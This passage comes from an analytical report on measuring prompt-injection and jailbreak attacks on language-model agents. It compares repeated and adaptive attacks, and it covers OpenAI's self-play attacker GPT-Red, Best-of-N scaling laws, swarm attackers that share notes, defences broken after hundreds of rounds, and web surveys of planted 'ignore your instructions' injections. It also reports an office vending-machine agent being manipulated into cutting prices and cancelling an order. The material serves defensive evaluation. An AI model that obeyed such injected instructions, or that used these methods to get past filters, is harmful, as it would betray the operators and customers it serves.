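| Median time to a solution | 11.6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The first row counts pairs of a user and a challenge. Only 347 of the roughly 6,600 pairs involved automation.

Whether an attack is automated or manual doesn't determine whether it is adaptive. A script may work through a prepared list without using the replies, while a person typing prompts usually reads each reply. In one of the paper's examples, an automated session reached a hidden database table on its 614th and last attempt. In another, a user working by hand got the secret string with the twelfth message. The gap of 22 percentage points may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to how well either group used feedback.

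Users also chose their own method. Those who solved a challenge by hand in a few minutes had no reason to write a script, so the automated group probably faced harder problems. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user also worked by hand, and some may have turned to automation only after failing. Both effects would make automation look less effective than it is. But people who write scripts may also be more skilled or more determined, which would have the opposite effect. The data do not show which bias is larger. The mix of challenges probably does not explain the whole gap, because the automated group had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often with very few users.

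Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A script that succeeded on its fifth request could therefore count as manual work. This would remove quick successes from the automated group and make automated attacks appear to need more attempts and more time than they did. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that very fast automated solutions may look manual.

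### Developers' figures at one and at many attempts

Developers publish attack results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) reports those for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports those for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model.

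| Model | Test | Attacker's budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding agent, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacker | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
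| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injections by GPT-Red, no system-level safeguards | One final attack after practice on the target | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by GPT-Red | One final attack after practice on the target | 0.05% |

Readers cannot rank the models from these rows, because the attackers, tasks, budgets and ways of counting all differ. Even for Opus 4.6, the attack success rate after 200 attempts is 0% or 78.6%, depending on what the agent is doing. Comparisons within one test are safer. On Gray Swan's test, for example, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

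Repetition alone could explain the rise from 17.8% to 78.6% for Opus 4.6, as it could in Jain and colleagues' main experiment. Suppose 78.6% of the scenarios were breakable and the rest were not, and each attempt on a breakable scenario had a 22.6% chance of success. An attacker who never read a reply would then succeed 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, matching the published figures. An attacker who learned a great deal from the replies could also produce these figures.

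Whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios matters just as much for Fable 5. Its 0.41% is probably a share of attempts, because one broken scenario could be so small a share only if there were more than 240 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would break about 56% of them. If all the successes came from one scenario, the attacker would have broken only that one. The same rate could therefore describe an agent that is nearly secure or one that a persistent attacker can break in more than half the scenarios.

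In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate for similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, and higher if an attacker uses methods the test left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model than GPT-5.6, similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

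Safeguards outside the model can also change test results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without one. The online shop's operator would therefore need to test the assistant with the shop's own system prompt and filters.

Google lets the attacker adapt an injection before scoring but not during it, as in CAISI's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, one attacker model proposes injections and receives a probability score from the target. Google then measures how often the final injection extracts private information from a varied set of conversations that the attacker has not seen. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of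 adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) also trained Gemini on automatically generated injections, which lowered their success rate.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train against each other. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and used about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a main GPT-5 model. Each round went as follows:

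1. The training system chose a task, a target model, a goal for the attacker, and a place for the injection, such as one search result or file.
2. GPT-Red wrote a draft, tried it on the target and revised it. It could see what the target did, often with the probabilities of the words the target produced.
3. GPT-Red submitted a final version, and the system discarded the practice runs.
4. The system rejected attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing text a real attacker could not reach. It inserted valid ones into the target's task.
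5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The target earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusted both models.

When a target learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. In early runs with a single target, GPT-Red settled on a narrow set of methods, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many targets, which rewarded it for probing each one's weaknesses. GPT-Red uses feedback both in training and when it tests its draft attacks.

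Wallace and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps an attacker model that had not been through self-play. The attacker tried to make a GPT-5-series model break instructions in its system or developer message, either sequentially, seeing the results of earlier queries, or through independent attempts. With equal numbers of calls to the target model, the sequential attacker succeeded in more scenarios, and its lead grew as the number of calls increased.

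This is one of the closest comparisons to a history-blind control on a commercial developer's models, and the attacks that used feedback did better. However, the feedback could include word probabilities and judges' assessments as well as replies, while a customer attacking the shop's assistant would see only the replies. The lead also grew with the number of calls, which suggests that a test with very few calls would find a smaller benefit.

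The comparison with people is less well controlled, because participants differed widely in skill and chose their own number of attempts, while GPT-Red could practise on the target before submitting an attack. Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyse, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and better when it could practise. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, but Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack it would not consider.

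In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. Both could use feedback and apply what they learned in one scenario to the next, so the comparison measures the effect of GPT-Red's training. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers on Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A log of the messages sent to the real machine would leave out the practice, and with it much of the effort behind the attack.

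OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The low success rates against GPT-5.6 in the table may therefore be partly due to that training, and an equally capable attacker with a different style might do better. Wallace and colleagues tried to check for this by keeping some material out of training, including the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. These fixed attacks succeeded more often than GPT-Red's live attacks did in the copy of the competition. The tasks differed, but a replay can evidently be a demanding test if the tester selects strong attacks.

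## Longer campaigns and what short tests can predict

An operator who runs 15 attempts per scenario usually wants to know what an attacker could achieve with more attempts. Extrapolating to a longer campaign is risky because very different targets can produce similar results in a short test.

An attacker who learns nothing from the replies faces three hypothetical targets. On the first, every scenario has a 1% chance of success per attempt. On the second, 5% of scenarios have a 20% chance per attempt and the rest can't be broken. The third is like the second, except that the other 95% of scenarios each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt.

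| Attempts | Every scenario at 1% | 5% at 20%, the rest at zero | 5% at 20%, the rest at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 15 | 14.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 5.0% | 65.1% |

A tester who knows only the single-attempt average can't tell these targets apart. With 15 attempts per run, the tester can distinguish the first from the other two, but would need about 360,000 runs on each of the second and third to tell them apart. Those two differ in scenarios where attacks almost never succeed within 15 attempts, and these scenarios determine the results over 10,000 attempts.

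### How a spread of chances produces a power law

Best-of-N, the attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request without reading the replies, is cheap enough to run for a very long time. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used it on 159 harmful requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. One plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 41% for 100 altered copies and 78% for 10,000. For many models the success rate roughly followed a power law,

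−log(ASR@N) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With b at 0.3, for example, a success rate of 50% would rise to 71% after ten times as many attempts and to 84% after a hundred times as many.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this slow rise comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. If attempts on one request are independent, the chance that they have all failed shrinks by the same factor with each attempt, which is much faster than a power law. The paper confirmed that individual requests behave this way. Across many requests, however, attacks succeed early on the easy ones, and the curve then depends on increasingly hard ones.

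Suppose scenarios' chances of being broken on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every scenario had a 50% chance instead, only 0.2% would remain unbroken after nine attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unbroken share falls as a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of scenarios with a very small chance p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹.

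Their explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B. Success against this model rose faster than any power law because Best-of-N broke every request within the budget, leaving no very hard requests to slow the rise.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000. For text attacks the average error was 4.4 percentage points, though the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

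Shorter tests can also work if the tester models how the chance of success varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* modeled this variation with a beta distribution and used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Its average error was 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the plug-in estimate. In one case, it used only ten attempts per request to predict a success rate of 93.05% after 50. The true rate was 93.3%, and the plug-in estimate was 71%.

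That case had a high success rate and a target only five times further out. Longer forecasts depend heavily on the fitted exponent. The method extends a measured result with

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts tested and α describes how many scenarios have very small chances. If half the scenarios fall within 15 attempts, the forecast for 1,500 is 92% with α at 0.4 and 80% with α at 0.2. A test with a few dozen scenarios may not be able to tell those two values apart.

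Which of two attacks works better can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altered text did worse than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed exponent exists. In tests on small open models, the exponent measured at each point on the curve rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 in the range of 100 to 1,000 attempts. A power law fitted early would then underestimate later success, as some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did. Biroli also thinks that the sudden acceleration other researchers have reported at the end of such curves comes from using a limited set of requests, because once only the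 hardest request is left, the curve follows that request alone.

Biroli's five-parameter alternative predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 altered prompts to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another. But fitting Biroli's method took 30,000 calls per request (300 replies to each of 100 altered prompts), three times as many as the attack it was predicting. The method also predicts what the judge will flag, which is not always harmful. When people checked a sample from one model, they considered only 14% of the main judge's flagged replies harmful. The forecasts worked about as well with a stricter judge, which was right 79% of the time.

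In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a slightly different problem, which is how a developer can predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the huge number of different prompts that users send. They measured the probability that each prompt in a small sample would produce a forbidden answer. They then took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them so that they should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts.

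They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and was too low 72% of the time.

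All these forecasts assume that later attempts come from the same source as earlier ones. Biroli excludes attacks such as PAIR for this reason, and Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. A tester can use these methods for a repeated prompt or an attacker who ignores earlier results, but has no comparable evidence that they work for an attacker who learns from those results.

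### Adaptive attacks over dozens and hundreds of rounds

Researchers can instead run the longer attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections against web-browsing agents, allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used an existing injection, and later attempts adapted it. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the target. With adaptation, the rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models.

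This compares one attempt with as many as 64, but a calculation can rule out plain repetition for some targets. The originals succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. If repeated attempts were independent, sending them 64 times would break at most 27% of tasks, a limit reached only if all tasks were equally hard. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the 0.49%, the limit is 52%. New wording must therefore have helped against GPT-5.5, although a history-blind attacker might have found it too. For Sonnet 5, the same limit is 73%, so repetition alone could explain the result.

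Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran much longer campaigns on a target that resembled the shop's assistant and had three secrets in its system prompt. An attacker model wrote ten attacks per round. In later rounds it revised the most successful ones, used patterns in the target's replies and tried underused strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, was both the attacker and the target. A defence counted as broken when the leak score reached 0.9 out of 1, which normally meant that one reply contained all three secrets.

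| Defence | Round in which it broke | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the user's input | 39 | About 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | About 490 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 | About 840 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 | About 2,770 |
| All of these together | Did not break in 500 | 5,000 |
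| Filter on the assistant's output | Did not break in 500 | 5,000 |

None of these defences had broken in a first test of 25 rounds, which involved 250 attacks on each defence, ten times the limit of a short-horizon test. Leak scores stayed close to zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a tester watching them would have had little warning.

Deep and colleagues don't report a fixed or history-blind arm with the same number of attacks, so we can't tell from their campaigns how much the attacker gained by reading replies. A defence can break late even if the attacker learns nothing. With a constant one-in-277 chance of breaking in each round, it would last 277 rounds on average, and a 25-round test would break it only 9% of the time. The break times also appear to come from one extended campaign per defence. If the chance per round is constant, a single break at round 277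 is compatible with an average anywhere from about 75 to about 11,000 rounds, so the order of the defences in the table is uncertain.

The leak rate is better evidence that the attacks improved. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, 0.4% of attacks leaked something in the 25-round test and 3.8% did over 277 rounds. If the rate had been 3.8% throughout and the attacks had been independent, the chance of so few leaks in the short test's 250 attacks would have been below 0.1%. But many attacks were revisions of the same earlier message, so they weren't fully independent and would tend to succeed or fail together.

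The output filter leaked nothing in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. This result is partly due to the test's design, because the filter blocks replies that contain pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program checks for the secrets and for phrases copied from that prompt. A reply that gave a secret in encoded form would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge this gap.

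Even so, a filter of this kind should stop exact copies of the shop's code however many messages the attacker sends, because persuading the assistant doesn't affect the filter. A short test can therefore predict more about exact copies than about encoded ones or defences that depend on the model's judgement.

### A swarm that keeps notes

A larger attack can use many attacker models at once. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Google DeepMind researchers assigned eight teams of two agents to each scenario. The agents saw scores for their own attacks, looked up the best attacks found so far and left notes for one another. Each agent could query the target 20 times, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario.

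In each of the 100 synthetic scenarios, the attacker had to make the target call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one for logging a health reading during a tutoring task. The goals were mostly harmless in themselves, and the researchers switched off the defences Gemini has outside the model. The results therefore measure how well a model keeps to its user's instructions, not how often a finished product would cause harm.

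With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% at the full budget. If the attack had kept succeeding at a constant rate, the target would have resisted in at least 74%. The attack seems to have become more effective over time, but with only 13 successes in the first 150 queries and 21 in the rest, chance could explain the difference.

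The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the number of queries. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in every scenario for 150 queries. A tester using that attacker would have had no successes from which to forecast the stronger attacker's 13% success rate.

The study also measured what an attacker gains by learning from one scenario to the next. Each team started with a strategy from a shared store. In the first condition, the store stayed empty. In the second, it began empty, and the system added a new strategy when a successful attack matched none in it. In the third, it held strategies from earlier runs against an older Gemini model and didn't change. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries.

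| Attacker | Store stayed empty | Store began empty and grew | Store filled beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 5% | 34% |

Letting the store grow lowered resistance by 30 points with either attacker. Agents could adapt within each scenario in all three conditions, so the difference measures what carried over from earlier scenarios. A short test that clears the attacker's memory between scenarios would miss the attacker's gain from earlier scenarios, although clearing it is the right choice for isolating feedback.

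The gain may be smaller in practice, because real applications differ more than the 100 test scenarios did. The same procedure generated all the scenarios and always put the injection in the last tool result, so a trick that worked in one had a good chance of working in the next. On the other hand, the 30-point gain is an average over a run that began with an empty store, and an attacker who kept the store would start the next hundred scenarios with an advantage.

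### Attacks become less varied

Learning from success can also make an attacker's attempts less varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported this when training an attacker and a defender together, and Tava (2026) tried to reproduce and measure it in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava's attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for success. Each of the 12 training rounds updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

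Tava measured variety as the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same harmful request, using a model that turns text into vectors. After 12 rounds, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's variety. Some of the loss came from longer messages, which tend to score as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, the runs retained 71%, 68% and 72%.

Variety didn't fall steadily. In two runs it first rose well above its starting level, and it fell below 75% only after about ten attacker updates. Meanwhile, the attacks shifted towards framing the request as fiction or a hypothetical, which accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

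Over the same period, first-attempt success against an untrained copy of the defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. By the end, at least one of eight attempts worked for every request, so the narrowing didn't reduce success against a target that stayed the same. The narrowing could matter more if the operator fixes the weakness that the favoured approach exploits, or if the remaining scenarios need a different approach, because the attacker may then have to relearn approaches it had stopped using.

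These results come from 26 test requests, and Tava stopped training after seeing promising interim results, which may exaggerate the effect. The study also can't show whether training the two together caused the loss, because it had no run in which the defender stayed fixed during training.

### What real attackers appear to do

First-hand evidence from real attacks is limited, and most of it concerns injections planted on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines. They confirmed about 15,400 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The most common template told AI systems to ignore their instructions and return random numbers. In the main web sample, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to deter or detect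 AI crawlers, and only 2% came from users' comments.

Most of these injections are therefore fixed text, and few look like attempts at theft. They also seldom work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% when smaller models read plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

A post on Google's security blog describes a similar search of archived web pages. Google's staff mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to help or deter AI readers. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were generally simple and didn't use the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their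 work.

Neither search can show that real attackers don't adapt. Both began with lists of familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would tend to miss an attacker who had changed the wording after it failed. A web page also doesn't show earlier versions of an injection. The share of repeated templates partly reflects copying within sites, since four of Khodayari and colleagues' ten most common templates each appeared on a single host.

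Adapting an attack is also hard on web pages, because someone who hides text on a page may never learn which agents read it or what they did. A customer typing to the shop's assistant sees every reply, but neither web survey covered those conversations, which are in the operator's logs. The operator could search the logs for accounts that reword a refused request, and the results would be more relevant evidence than either survey.

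### What a short test leaves out

A longer campaign allows more attempts, and it also brings changes that a short test normally excludes. Some of these changes make a forecast from a short test too low, and others make it too high.

| Omission | What can happen in a campaign | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Learning across targets | The attacker reuses what worked elsewhere | Too low |
| Better attackers | The attacker switches to a stronger model | Too low |
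| Delayed effects | Planted text causes harm in a later session | Too low |
| Detection and account bans | The operator ends the attack early | Too high |
| Patches | The operator blocks a method that worked | Usually too high |
| Cost | The attacker gives up when success isn't worth the expense | Too high |
| Loss of variety | The attacker keeps using one approach | Too high |

Account bans can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose every scenario has a 1% chance of success per attempt, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account suspended. Without bans, an attacker would succeed about 99% of the time over 500 attempts. With bans, an attacker with one account succeeds only about 9% of the time, however many attempts they are willing to make, but one who can open 20 accounts succeeds about 85% of the time. The protection therefore depends mainly on how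 hard it is to get another account. Bans also protect less against indirect injection, where the attacker may not need an account.

Cost limits some attacks much more than others. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running Best-of-N with 100 samples on GPT-4o at $9, a price that would deter almost no attacker. A swarm that makes hundreds of queries with a leading model is worth paying for only if the target is more valuable or the attacker can reuse the result.

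Patches usually make a forecast too high because the attacker loses methods that worked. Old attacks can quickly stop working; for example, all the saved competition attacks failed against GPT-5.6. But a change to the model, the system prompt or a tool can also introduce a weakness that the earlier test could not have found, which would make the forecast too low.

The success rule can miss attacks whose effects are delayed. If the shop's assistant saves notes about customers, an attacker could plant an instruction that does nothing until another employee opens the same record a week later. Jiang and colleagues' multi-turn attacks on agents spread text over several places, but a test that scores only the current session would still count the planted note as a failed attack. To catch it, the tester would have to keep the assistant's stored data, run ordinary tasks afterwards and check their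 results too.
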